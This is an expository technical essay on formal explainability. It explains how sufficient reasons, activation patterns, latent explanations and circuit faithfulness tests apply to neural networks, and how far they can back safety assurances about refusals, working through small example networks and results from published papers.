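# Can formal sufficient-reason explanations of a network's internals support safety assurances?

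## Sufficient reasons, circuits and verification: the background

A sufficient reason is a set of facts about one input to a machine-learning model that guarantees the model's output, whatever the rest of the input is. The idea comes from formal explainability, a branch of computer science that uses logic and automated provers to explain the decisions of trained models. Researchers developed it for classifiers, programs that sort loan applications, medical records or images into classes. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a journal's automatic editor that rejects a paper because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, regardless of its content. Anyone given this explanation can predict that the editor will reject every other paper that meets both conditions.

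Explanations of language models could be used in a similar way. Suppose a model refuses an auditor's harmful request, and the auditor obtains an explanation that certain phrases in the request, or certain parts of the network, were enough to produce the refusal. The auditor wants to know whether anything follows about the next harmful request, which will be worded differently and may come from someone trying to get around the refusal. A list of things that "mattered" has no strict implications, but a sufficient reason does, and their extent depends on what the explanation holds fixed and how widely the rest may vary.

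### The definition, worked by hand

Take a model f, an input x and a subset S of the input's features. Write (x_S; z) for the input that takes the features in S from x and all the others from some other input z; such an input is a completion of x_S. Then S is a sufficient reason for the output f(x) if

f(x_S; z) = f(x) for every z in the domain,

where the domain is the declared set of inputs under consideration. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, use this form and set beside it the contrastive reason, a set of features whose change can alter the output while the others stay as they are in x. The difference is in the quantifier. Sufficiency requires the output to hold for every completion, and a contrastive reason requires only one change that breaks it.

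All the features of x together are trivially sufficient, so the interesting reasons are small. A sufficient reason is subset-minimal if removing any feature from it would break the guarantee, and cardinally minimal if no other sufficient reason has fewer features.

A crude, hypothetical refusal filter has three yes/no features. Feature x1 is on if the request names a dangerous substance, x2 if it asks for instructions, and x3 if it asks for quantities. The filter refuses when x1 and at least one of the others are on, so f = x1 AND (x2 OR x3). The auditor's request has all three features, (1,1,1), and the filter refuses it. A table that checks every subset of the features has eight rows.

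| Features held fixed | What the completions give | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 refusals, 5 answers | no |
| 1 | an answer at (1,0,0) | no |
| 2 | answers at (0,1,0) and (0,1,1) | no |
| 3 | answers at (0,0,1) and (0,1,1) | no |
| 1, 2 | refusals at (1,1,0) and (1,1,1) | yes, minimal |
| 1, 3 | refusals at (1,0,1) and (1,1,1) | yes, minimal |
| 2, 3 | an answer at (0,1,1) | no |
| 1, 2, 3 | a refusal at (1,1,1) | yes, not minimal |

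The minimal sufficient reasons are {1,2} and {1,3}. To find the contrastive reasons, we look for the smallest changes that turn the refusal into an answer. Switching off feature 1 is enough, and so is switching off features 2 and 3 together, though neither of those two is enough alone. So the minimal contrastive reasons are {1} and {2,3}.

Each sufficient reason here shares a feature with each contrastive reason, and this must hold in general. If a sufficient set and a contrastive set had no feature in common, one could change the output by altering the contrastive features while keeping the sufficient ones fixed, which contradicts sufficiency. Building on Raymond Reiter's work on fault diagnosis in the 1980s, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) that the minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature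 with every contrastive reason, and vice versa. It follows that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient reason if and only if it belongs to some minimal contrastive one, which *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states as a separate proposition.

Darwiche and Hirth (2020) prove in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* that if two decisions share a sufficient reason, the decisions must be equal. An auditor who knows that {1,2} is a sufficient reason for refusal therefore knows that the filter will refuse any request that names a dangerous substance and asks for instructions. The auditor cannot infer from {1,2} how the filter will treat (1,0,1), although the filter refuses that request too.

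Darwiche and Hirth's example has the same gap. Their college admits anyone who passed the entrance exam and has at least one of an earlier application, a high grade average or work experience. Greg has two sufficient reasons for admission, the exam plus his earlier application and the exam plus his work experience. Susan gets in only on the exam plus her grades. Greg's grades are poor, so that combination is not one of his sufficient reasons, and a complete list of them would not have revealed that Susan would be admitted.

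### Three names for one idea

The literature uses several terms for this notion. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, called it a PI-explanation, after the prime implicants of classical logic, which are irreducible combinations of conditions that make a formula true. Their method first compiles the classifier into a decision diagram, a graph of simple tests that gives the same answer as the classifier on every input, and then reads the explanations off the diagram. Their running example is also a college. An applicant with work experience, a first application, a passed exam and good grades has three PI-explanations: work experience and good grades; work experience, a first application and a passed exam; and a first application, a passed exam and good grades. All three are subset-minimal, but only the first, which has two conditions,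 is cardinally minimal.

Compiling a classifier can take exponential time and space. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) avoids compilation by writing the model as a set of constraints and using a solver to find one explanation at a time. These are called "abductive explanations" because abduction is reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would entail it. Here the observation is the prediction and the hypotheses are the input's feature values. The method works for any model that can be expressed as constraints, and the paper tests it on small neural networks.

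Darwiche and Hirth then adopted "sufficient reason" to distinguish it from related notions, such as the complete reason, which joins all the sufficient reasons for a decision with "or". *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) credits their paper with the first use of the term, though that paper cites another that used it. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) confirms that the three terms correspond and renames contrastive explanations "necessary reasons", a phrase that Darwiche and Hirth had used for something else.

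The 2018 papers also share a test case. The classifier of Shih and colleagues predicted "Republican" from one US congressman's votes on 16 issues, and the shortest sufficient reasons for that prediction contained nine votes. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks on the same data and found sufficient reasons of three to five votes. A sufficient reason describes one trained function, not the congressman, so its guarantee no longer applies if a developer retrains the model.

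### Finding a reason by deletion

The standard way to find one subset-minimal reason is greedy deletion, which Ignatiev and colleagues set out in 2018. The algorithm starts with every feature fixed at its value in x. It then takes the features one at a time and uses a solver to check whether the remaining fixed features would still guarantee the output if this one were free to vary. If they would, the algorithm frees that feature permanently; otherwise it keeps the feature fixed. An input with n features needs n solver calls.

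A single pass is enough because the guarantee is monotone, meaning that fixing more features can never break it. A feature that was needed while many others were fixed is therefore still needed when fewer are. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) states that any sufficient reason that is not minimal contains at least one feature that can be removed on its own, so there is no need to try removing pairs or larger groups.

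For the refusal filter, testing the features for removal in the order 1, 2, 3 gives {1,3}. Removing feature 1 breaks the guarantee, so it stays. Removing feature 2 leaves {1,3}, which is still sufficient, so feature 2 goes. Removing feature 3 as well would leave only {1}, which is not sufficient, so feature 3 stays. Testing in the order 3, 2, 1 gives {1,2} instead.

Ignatiev and colleagues saw this effect in images of handwritten digits. When they deleted pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right, the remaining explanation was in the bottom part of the image. They conceded that it was logically correct but gave a user no reasonable hint of why the network chose that digit. Deleting the pixels far from the centre first gave a different, equally valid explanation. An auditor who receives one sufficient reason therefore sees only one of possibly very many, selected by the order in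 which the algorithm tried deletions.

The size of a reason also matters, because a reason that fixes most of an input's features covers only inputs that closely resemble that one. On small tabular datasets with 9 to 32 features, their subset-minimal reasons fixed 60.5% of the features on average, and some inputs needed every feature fixed. Cardinally minimal reasons were somewhat smaller but took much longer to find, and on several datasets the search ran out of time.

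### Why not use importance scores?

The explanation tools LIME, Anchor and SHAP need far less computation than formal sufficient reasons and are much more popular, but none of them checks every completion. LIME samples altered copies of the input, records the model's outputs and fits a simple linear model to them. Anchor looks for an if-then rule under which the output stays the same for a high proportion of sampled alterations. SHAP assigns each feature a number based on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

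*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) measures errors in heuristic explanations. Its example is a small model that sorts animals into classes. For a pit viper, which the model correctly labels a reptile, Anchor produced the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins, therefore reptile". A toad in the same dataset also fits the rule, but the model labels it an amphibian. A correct sufficient reason for the pit viper's label needed six facts: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

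They then trained larger models (ensembles of decision trees) on five public datasets and used a solver to look for a counterexample to each explanation.

| Dataset | Inputs | LIME explanations with a counterexample | Anchor explanations with a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult (income) | 5,579 | 61.3% | 80.5% |
| lending | 4,414 | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| recidivism | 3,696 | 94.1% | 99.4% |
| compas (reoffending) | 778 | 71.9% | 84.4% |
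| german (credit) | 1,000 | 85.3% | 99.7% |

These figures count heavily against reading the explanations as guarantees, but Anchor was designed only to produce explanations that hold with high probability, and Shih and colleagues describe an anchor as a probabilistic extension of a PI-explanation. The solver could also pick any combination of feature values, including combinations that no real person could have. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) repeated the test with background knowledge about which values occur together, and some of the counterexamples disappeared, so the failure rate depends partly on which inputs the solver may consider.

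The complaint against Shapley values is different because it applies even when they are computed exactly. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) showed that they can give weight to features that appear in no minimal sufficient reason and zero to features that do appear in one. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) illustrates this with a decision tree that has four yes/no features. For the input (0,0,0,0), the only minimal sufficient reason is {2,3,4}, so feature 1 counts as irrelevant. Yet feature 1 has the largest Shapley value, 0.17, while the other three each get −0.12.

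They then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no variables. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one of the function's 16 inputs. Counting each input of each function separately, the rate is about one in ten.

A defender of Shapley values could reply that feature 1 does have an influence in the example tree, since fixing it at 0 and leaving everything else open raises the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. The score measures effects on averages, while the sufficient reason identifies what forces the output. The two don't always diverge in practice. Ignatiev and colleagues reported in 2020 a strong correlation between contrastive explanations and the output of the SHAP tool. But an auditor can't derive a prediction about the next request from a score of 0.17, however well it summarises averages.

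### Inside a network: activations, circuits and patching

So far the facts in an explanation have been facts about the input. The proposal at issue here is to use facts about a network's internals instead, and a tiny network is the easiest place to see what those are. Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, give one with three inputs, each between 0 and 4, and two hidden neurons:

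h1 = ReLU(2·x1 + x3)

h2 = ReLU(−x1 + x2 − x3)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network then computes a score for class 1, h1 − 4·h2, and uses its negative as the score for class 2. It picks the class with the larger score, or class 1 if they tie. The input (1,1,3) gives h1 = 5 and h2 = 0, so the scores are 5 and −5 and the network picks class 1. The multipliers are the network's weights, which stay fixed after training, while the values 5 and 0 are activations, which the network computes for each input.

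A language model is a much larger network of the same kind. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Most layers contain both attention heads and neurons like those above. For each position in the text, an attention head computes how much weight to give that position and each earlier one, then brings a weighted mix of their information into the current position. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes that token more likely to come next. A refusal is therefore a sequence of tokens rather than a single class as in the filter, so anyone who wants to treat it as an output f(x) must first decide which sequences count as refusals.

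A network's components are its neurons, attention heads and similar parts. A circuit is a subset of these components, with their connections, that researchers propose is responsible for a behaviour. They usually test a circuit by patching, which means running the model while replacing the activations of the components outside the circuit, then checking whether the behaviour persists. The replacement may be zero, an average over many inputs, or the activation from another input.

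Someone might propose that h1 alone is the circuit behind class 1 in the small network. On the input (1,1,3), h2 is already zero, so patching it with zero changes nothing and the proposal passes. But patching h2 with 4, its value on the input (0,4,0), lowers the score for class 1 to 5 − 16 = −11 and flips the output.

The proposal also fails on another input, (0,4,0), even with the same zero patch. The original network puts this input in class 2, but holding h2 at zero makes both scores 0, and the tie goes to class 1. Whether a circuit "suffices" depends on the replacement values and the inputs, so a claim of sufficiency has to include both.

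### What a verifier decides, and at what price

Patching tests one replacement at a time, whereas a verifier is a program that tries to check all of them at once. It takes a network, a domain and a property, and returns a proof that the property holds at every point of the domain, a counterexample, or an inconclusive result if it runs out of time or precision.

Kolárik and colleagues describe how to check whether a reason is sufficient using a single formula. It combines the network's equations, the limits of the domain, the fixed feature values and the condition that the output differs from the original. If a solver finds values that satisfy the formula, those values are a counterexample. If it proves that none exist, the reason is sufficient.

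The set {x1, x3} is a candidate reason for (1,1,3). With x1 = 1 and x3 = 3, h1 is always 5, and h2 is ReLU(x2 − 4), which is zero for every x2 up to 4. No value of x2 in the domain changes the class, so the reason holds. But if the domain runs to 6 instead of 4, the solver can set x2 = 6. Then h2 = 2, the score for class 1 is 5 − 8 = −3, and the guarantee no longer holds, although the network and the input are unchanged.

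According to Bassan's lecture slides *Formal XAI*, verifiers could handle fewer than 100 neurons in 2017 and about 10 million in 2023–2025, but they still can't be applied to state-of-the-art models. The obstacle is partly engineering and partly the logical form of the questions, which complexity theory classifies by their use of "there exists" and "for all". Below, "quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

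NP contains "there exists" questions for which anyone can quickly check a proposed solution. "Is there a change to at most five features that flips the output?" is an NP question, because a proposed change can be checked by running the model once on the altered input. coNP contains "for all" questions, for which one counterexample quickly proves that the answer is no. "Is this set of features sufficient?" is a coNP question, because the answer is no if any choice of values for the other features changes the output. When the answer is yes, there is no known short proof that works in general.

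Σ₂ᵖ (read "sigma-two-p") combines the two in questions of the form "Is there a choice such that, for all responses, something holds?" One example is "Is there a sufficient reason with at most five features?" Even checking whether a given set of five features is sufficient is a coNP question. Barceló and colleagues proved that for ReLU networks these questions are as hard as any in their respective classes (see the section on hardness). Greedy deletion avoids the combined question, but it requires answering n separate "for all" questions and accepting whatever minimal set results. These classifications describe the worst case, and solvers often finish quickly on particular networks.

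A safety assurance is a justified claim that a stated unwanted behaviour will not occur, or will occur at most at a stated rate, under stated conditions. An example is "This model will refuse every request for nerve-agent synthesis of up to 2,000 tokens", once those requests and what counts as a refusal are defined. This claim has the form "for all requests x in the domain, f(x) is a refusal". A sufficient reason is local because it starts from one request that the model has already refused and covers only the requests that match it on the features in S.

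Bassan and colleagues also define a global sufficient reason, a set of features that is sufficient at every input in the domain. It still identifies only which features determine the output, not what the output is. In the refusal filter, the only global sufficient reason is the set of all three features, and the filter still answers the request (1,0,0), which names the dangerous substance but asks for neither instructions nor quantities.

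## Applying the definition to neurons, activations and circuits

Applying the definition inside a network requires deciding again what stays fixed and what varies. Researchers have tried three options. An explanation can fix which neurons are active. It can also fix part of an intermediate representation, the numbers a network computes partway from input to output. Or it can name a circuit, whose components keep working normally while patching overwrites all the others. Each option leads to claims that certain internals "were enough", but the claims guarantee different things.

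### Patterns of active neurons

A ReLU neuron is on if its output is above zero and off if its output is zero. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, build explanations from these two states. A decision pattern marks some neurons as on and others as off, and leaves the rest open. It implies an output property, such as "the network picks class 1", if

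for every input X: if X produces the pattern, the output for X has the property.

A pattern is minimal if dropping any neuron from it breaks the implication. Their example is a network with two inputs and two hidden layers:

a1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), a2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

b1 = ReLU(0.5·a1 − 0.2·a2), b2 = ReLU(−0.5·a1 + 0.1·a2)

The score for class 1 is b1 − b2, and the score for class 2 is its negative. The pattern "a1 on, a2 off" implies class 1, because when a1 is positive and a2 is zero, b1 is positive and b2 is zero, which gives class 1 the higher score. Neither condition alone implies class 1. The input (3.5, 2.5) turns a1 on, but it also gives a2 = 6, and the network picks class 2. With the input (−1, −1), a2 is off, but so are all the other neurons, and the scores tie.

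The pattern covers every input where x1 is greater than x2 and x1 + x2 is at most zero. Gopinath and colleagues prove that linear inequalities describe the region a pattern covers whenever the pattern includes every neuron that feeds into the neurons it mentions. Such patterns often cover very little. One that records every neuron's state may fit only the original input and a few near-copies. Patterns confined to one later layer group more inputs together, but if that layer is close to the output, the implication is uninteresting. In the example, saying that "b1 on, b2 off" implies class 1 almost restates the score.

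The implication helps an auditor with requests that nobody has run only if the auditor knows which requests produce the pattern. Running the model on a request would show whether it produces the pattern, but it would also give the model's answer, so the auditor would no longer need the implication. For patterns that extend back to the input, the inequalities define the region of requests that produce them. A layer pattern corresponds to a union of such regions, with up to one for every on/off combination of the earlier neurons, so the number of regions can double with each earlier neuron.

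For networks too large for a proof, Gopinath and colleagues suggest accepting a high probability that the property holds when the pattern does. This probabilistic condition is the internal counterpart of a δ-sufficient reason.

### Conditions on an intermediate representation

ProtoPNet is an image classifier that compares parts of a new image with prototypes, which are stored representations of parts of training images. It explains each prediction by showing the prototypes that matched best. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, by Soria, Chihani and colleagues, examines whether those matches guarantee the prediction.

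Let f be the part of the network that turns an image into its intermediate, or latent, representation. Let v be the image to be explained and c its predicted class. An explanation E puts a condition on latent representations, and f(v) meets it. E is a correct abductive latent explanation if

for every image x: if f(x) meets the condition, the network predicts c for x.

The "for every" still ranges over inputs, as in an ordinary sufficient reason. But the condition can now be any statement about the representation, rather than a requirement that certain pixels equal those of v.

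The worked example has two classes, emperor penguin and royal penguin, and five prototypes. The network scores how strongly each prototype appears in the image, multiplies these scores by fixed weights and adds the results.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Strength in image 1 | Strength in image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
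| black back | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| **Emperor score** | | | 47 | 137 |
| **Royal score** | | | 115 | 115 |

The network labels image 1 a royal penguin, by 115 to 47. If ProtoPNet reports only the strongest match, its explanation is the royal beak. This means that the royal beak matches with strength 8 and no other match is stronger. Image 2 meets the same condition, but the network labels it an emperor penguin, by 137 to 115.

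To test a candidate explanation, Soria and colleagues compute an interval for the strength of each prototype and then check the worst case. For each rival class, they set a prototype's strength to the top of its interval if the prototype favours the rival, and to the bottom if it favours the original prediction. If the original class still wins against every rival, the explanation is correct. Because the final scores are weighted sums, this check needs only simple arithmetic, not a solver.

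For image 1, the royal beak alone fails the test. The other four strengths could be anywhere from 0 to 8, and in the worst case the emperor penguin scores 216 and the royal penguin 120. Adding the next strongest match, the neck patch at 3, caps the remaining three strengths at 3. The royal penguin then wins 95 to 81 even in the worst case, so the two prototypes are a correct explanation. The neck patch belongs in the explanation even though it is evidence for the emperor penguin, because its low strength limits how much evidence for that species there can be.

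Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven image datasets and measured how large correct explanations had to be. One method builds an explanation by adding whole prototypes, strongest first. The other adds pairs of one location in the latent representation and one prototype. The distances between prototypes are known, so by the triangle inequality, a location's distance from one prototype limits its distance from the others.

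| Dataset | Prototypes needed | Pairs needed, correct predictions | Pairs needed, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 8.8 | 6.2 | none sampled |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 41.4 | 6.6 | 19.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photos) | 896.6 | 276.7 | 394.3 |
| Oxford Flowers | 287.7 | 394.8 | 973.5 |
| Oxford Pet | 77.7 | 748.9 | 18,130 |
| Stanford Cars | 24.9 | 992.1 | 31,633.6 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 239.3 | 670.9 | 98,000 |

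These figures are averages, and those for pairs come from five images per class on every dataset except CIFAR-10. Only for MNIST were ten prototypes enough on average. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of the original ProtoPNet explanations for these models are misleading. For the misclassified birds and pets, the explanation had to include every pair, so it covers only images with exactly the same similarity scores as the image being explained.

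They also present the large sizes as a finding about prototype networks and not as a limitation of their method. The results only partly support this. The worst case lets each strength vary freely within its interval, even if no image could produce that combination, so the test can reject correct explanations. The choice of bounds also matters a great deal. On MNIST, bounds based on intersecting spheres needed 675 pairs, while bounds from the triangle inequality needed 6.2 for the same network. Some of the size must therefore come from the method. Because the test can reject correct explanations, "minimal" here means that removing any pair makes the test fail, which is weaker than saying that some real image would then break the guarantee.

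The "for all" in a latent condition can also range over far fewer cases. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, describe an image's representation in terms of human concepts such as "harbour" or "forest". A set of concepts is sufficient if the prediction stays the same whichever of the other concepts are erased from that image's representation. For some ship images, "harbour" alone is sufficient. With n other concepts there are 2ⁿ combinations to try, but if restoring a concept never moves the prediction away from the original class, it is enough to erase them all and run the rest of the model once. Canizales and colleagues support that assumption with experiments but do not prove it. Even when it holds, the guarantee covers only edited versions of one image's representation. To extend their findings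 to other images, they count which explanations recur across a collection, which gives evidence of a tendency but no guarantee.

### Circuits and the missing "for all"

Claims about circuits often use the word "sufficient" for something weaker still. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, define circuits and sufficient reasons side by side, which makes the difference easy to see. With M for the model and C for the circuit run on its own, the circuit is locally sufficient for an input x if

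C(x) = M(x).

The test for local sufficiency compares two outputs on one input, with the other neurons removed. It checks only that case, whereas a sufficient reason must hold for every completion. The circuit {h1} in the previous section's small network passed a test of this kind on (1,1,3), but failed with a different patch value and on a different input. A locally sufficient circuit is therefore not necessarily a sufficient reason, even if the measurement was accurate.

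Adolfi and colleagues also define global sufficiency, which requires C(x) = M(x) for every input, and a patching version in which the replacement activations come from each input in a list. They link the gap between local and global claims to "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the model on a test set but not on other inputs. Finding globally sufficient circuits is also harder in theory than finding locally sufficient ones (see the section on hardness).

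Experiments on language models mostly test local sufficiency. *MechRL* (2026) searches for circuits in GPT-2 small, a language model with roughly 32,000 connections between components by the usual count. Its test runs the model on a "clean" prompt, replaces the value of every connection outside the circuit with its value from a "corrupted" prompt, and measures how far the predictions move. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) adds statistical guarantees for GPT-2 circuits, but only for an average over prompts. Its circuits recover an estimated 96 to 97% of the original behaviour on a task about completing sentences with the right name, though recovery could still be poor on some individual prompts. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) proves a claim for every prompt in a declared domain of 1,280 prompts, using a method described in the section on transformers.

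### Input-robust and patching-robust circuits

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) restores the missing quantifier. It defines two guarantees, since a circuit test depends on both the input and the replacement values. Let f(z) be the full network's output on z, f_C(z | α) the output when the circuit C computes normally on z while patching sets all the other components to the values α, and τ a tolerance.

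A circuit is input-robust over a domain Z, for one fixed α, if

the difference between f_C(z | α) and f(z) is at most τ, for every z in Z.

In their work Z consists of small neighbourhoods around a few chosen inputs, so it contains infinitely many points. A circuit is patching-robust for an input x if

the difference between f_C(x | α) and f(x) is at most τ, for every α that the other components can jointly take on some input in Z.

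In the small network, the circuit {h1} with h2 patched to zero matches the full network exactly as long as each input stays within 1 of its value in (1,1,3), because h2 is zero throughout that neighbourhood. The circuit is therefore input-robust there, and it is patching-robust over the same neighbourhood for the same reason. But if Z is the network's full domain, h2 can take any value from 0 to 4. This can change the score for class 1 by as much as 16, so the circuit fails for any tolerance below 16.

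To check these properties, Hadad and colleagues combine the circuit and the full network into one larger network and use a verifier to search for inputs on which the two outputs differ by too much. Circuits selected by ordinary tests on sampled inputs often fail this check, even in small image classifiers (see the section on solver experiments).

A tolerance of τ on every score guarantees the same predicted class only when the winner leads by more than 2τ. The main experiments of Hadad and colleagues bound only the score of the correct class, so a rival class could in principle still overtake it. A correct certificate can also explain nothing if the domain is too small. In one of their runs on images of digits, the procedure deleted every component and returned an empty circuit. The inputs and the sources of the patches all lay within about 0.01 of the original image, where the output hardly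 changed, so the empty circuit met the definition.

### States that no input produces

A model can often take any combination of input feature values, but its activations can't vary independently because the network computes them all from the same input. In the previous section, the patch that broke the circuit {h1} set h2 to 4 while h1 stayed at 5. No input produces that pair, because h2 reaches 4 only on the input (0,4,0), where h1 is 0.

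h1 = 5 still does not guarantee class 1 even if we count only combinations that really occur, which is arguably a fairer test. A latent explanation counts only these combinations, since its "for every" ranges over inputs. The input (2.5,4,0) gives h1 = 5 and h2 = 1.5, so the score for class 1 is 5 − 6 = −1.

The two approaches give different results for h1 = 7. Any input that gives h1 = 7 has x1 + x3 of at least 3.5, which keeps h2 at or below 0.5 and the score for class 1 at or above 5, so h1 = 7 guarantees class 1 for every input in the domain. But on the input (2,1,3), where h1 is 7, the circuit {h1} is not patching-robust over that domain, because the test can combine h1 = 7 with h2 = 4, which gives a score of 7 − 16 = −9.

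Patching-robustness is the stricter requirement. Suppose a circuit and the components outside it together make up every layer of the network, and the circuit is patching-robust for x. If an input in Z gives the circuit's components the same activations as x, the patched run is identical to the ordinary run on that input, so its output must be within τ of f(x). Patching-robustness therefore yields a latent explanation, but the h1 = 7 case shows that a latent explanation need not yield a patching-robust circuit.

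Unreachable combinations are irrelevant to an assurance about how an unmodified model answers requests. If a circuit fails a patching test only on those combinations, the test rejects it for the wrong reason. But the reachable combinations are hard to describe. Hadad and colleagues have the verifier run a second copy of the network to generate the patches, so that the patched values at least come from one real input. The circuit's own values come from a different input, so the full combination may still be unreachable.

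### Four kinds of minimality

Components also interact in ways that fixed input features cannot. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network of six nodes and two yes/no inputs. It combines the nodes by XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 when an odd number of its arguments are 1:

v1 = x2

v2 = v3 = x1

v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2

v6 = x2 ⊕ x2 = 0

The duplicates cancel, so the full network computes x2. A circuit is faithful if it also computes x2 for all four inputs when patching sets the remaining nodes to zero. The node v1 is faithful on its own. Adding v2 changes the output to x2 ⊕ x1, so the circuit is no longer faithful. Adding v3 as well restores x2.

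As a result, "minimal" has four meanings for circuits.

| Kind | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one particular component breaks the circuit | all six nodes |
| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | {v1, v2, v3} |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | {v2, v4} |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer components | {v1} |

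The circuit of all six nodes is only quasi-minimal, because v1 is essential to it but v6 has no effect. (Hadad and colleagues use the first five nodes as their example of quasi-minimality, but by their own definitions that circuit is also locally minimal, because removing any one of the five changes the result.) Removing any single node from {v1, v2, v3} breaks the circuit, but removing v2 and v3 together does not. No part of {v2, v4} can be removed, but the circuit is still twice as large as it needs to be.

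The network has only 64 possible circuits, so every one can be checked. Sixteen are faithful, and all 16 are quasi-minimal. Eight are locally minimal, five are subset-minimal and one is cardinally minimal. Greedy deletion, working from v6 back to v1, removes only v6, because removing any one of the remaining five nodes would make the circuit unfaithful. It returns those five nodes, although a circuit with one node is also faithful.

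Adolfi and colleagues, who introduced quasi-minimality for neural circuits, argue that this is roughly what happens in practice. A standard automatic method tests components one at a time and removes each one whose removal changes the behaviour little. This method is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which may contain many unnecessary components. Someone who treats such a circuit as the list of components responsible for a refusal could be wrong about most of them.

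### When adding a component is safe

Hadad and colleagues call a faithfulness test monotonic if, whenever a circuit passes, every larger circuit that contains it also passes. The same property made greedy deletion work for input features. If the test is monotonic, greedy deletion finds a subset-minimal circuit in a single pass, with one check per component. Without monotonicity, it can take repeated passes, with a total number of checks proportional to the square of the number of components, and still guarantee only local minimality.

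Monotonicity also restores the pairing between sufficient and contrastive reasons. The counterpart of a contrastive reason is a blocking set, a set of components whose removal disables every sufficient circuit. Under a monotonic test, any removal that breaks the full network is a blocking set, and the smallest set that shares a member with every blocking set is a cardinally minimal circuit. Without monotonicity, a removal can break the full network without being a blocking set. In the XOR network, removing v1 breaks the full network because the other five nodes cancel to zero, but {v2, v4} still computes x2 without v1.

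Hadad and colleagues prove that a test is monotonic under three conditions. First, it must simultaneously vary the input over a domain Z and the patches over all activations reachable from a domain Z′. Second, Z′ must contain Z. Third, the reachable activations must be "closed under concatenation", which means that if some components can take certain values on one input in Z′, and others can take certain values on another, then a single input in Z′ must produce all of those values. When a component joins the circuit, it computes its own value instead of receiving patches. The conditions ensure that the smaller circuit was already tested with that value as a patch, so if the smaller circuit passed, the larger one passes too.

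The closure condition is very hard to satisfy. The small network violates it because h1 = 5 and h2 = 4 are each reachable but never occur together. In a network with several layers, fixing all the activations in one layer also fixes the value of any neuron that takes its input from that layer. Closure would require every other value the neuron ever takes to be possible with those same activations, so it can hold only if the neuron never changes. If the components include every neuron, exact closure fails in any ordinary deep network whose later layers respond to the input.

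The theorem remains true, and a test can be monotonic without meeting the theorem's conditions. In an experiment on 50 images of digits, Hadad and colleagues computed a lower bound on circuit size that holds if the test is monotonic, and no circuit they found was smaller than the bound. This is consistent with the test being monotonic on this network but does not establish it.

A verifier could also enforce monotonicity by letting each patched component range over its own interval, one that contains every value the component could compute when the components feeding it range over theirs. The test would then include many more combinations of values that no input produces, so it may require larger circuits than are necessary for the real behaviour.

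### What counts as a component

None of these definitions specifies which parts of a network count as components. Hadad and colleagues leave the choice to the user. For digits they treat each of 31 neurons as a component, and for larger images they use between 8 and 72 convolutional filters, each of which detects one visual pattern across the whole image. They chose these levels to balance search difficulty against readability. Adolfi and colleagues treat every neuron as a unit, arguing that this better reflects what the network computes. *MechRL* instead removes connections.

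Language models make the choice of unit harder. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the superposition hypothesis, that a model stores more features than it has coordinates by giving them overlapping directions in activation space. If so, one neuron can help represent several unrelated concepts, and holding the neuron fixed does not hold any one of them fixed. An alternative unit is the feature found by a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary model that rewrites a network's activations in terms of a larger dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defends the ordinary neuron, as its title indicates.

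A proof of sufficiency does not settle this question. Minimality does not carry over from one type of unit to another, so a subset-minimal set of attention heads can still contain individual dimensions that contribute nothing. More readable units can also make the intervention less exact. Setting a neuron to zero is precise, but Canizales and colleagues note that erasing one concept from a representation may in practice change the strength of others. For example, a test that appears to remove "forest" and keep "harbour" may have weakened both.

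## What a sufficient reason rules out, and what excluding a behaviour requires

Suppose an auditor has chosen the units of explanation and has a proved sufficient reason for one safe output. Let B be the unwanted behaviour, such as answering a harmful request, and treat "not B" as the output to be explained. A reason for "not B" is easier to satisfy than a reason for one exact reply, because the reply may change with the unfixed features as long as it never shows B. The reason guarantees that B cannot occur on any input in the domain that matches the original on the fixed features, but it does not establish whether B can occur on other inputs.

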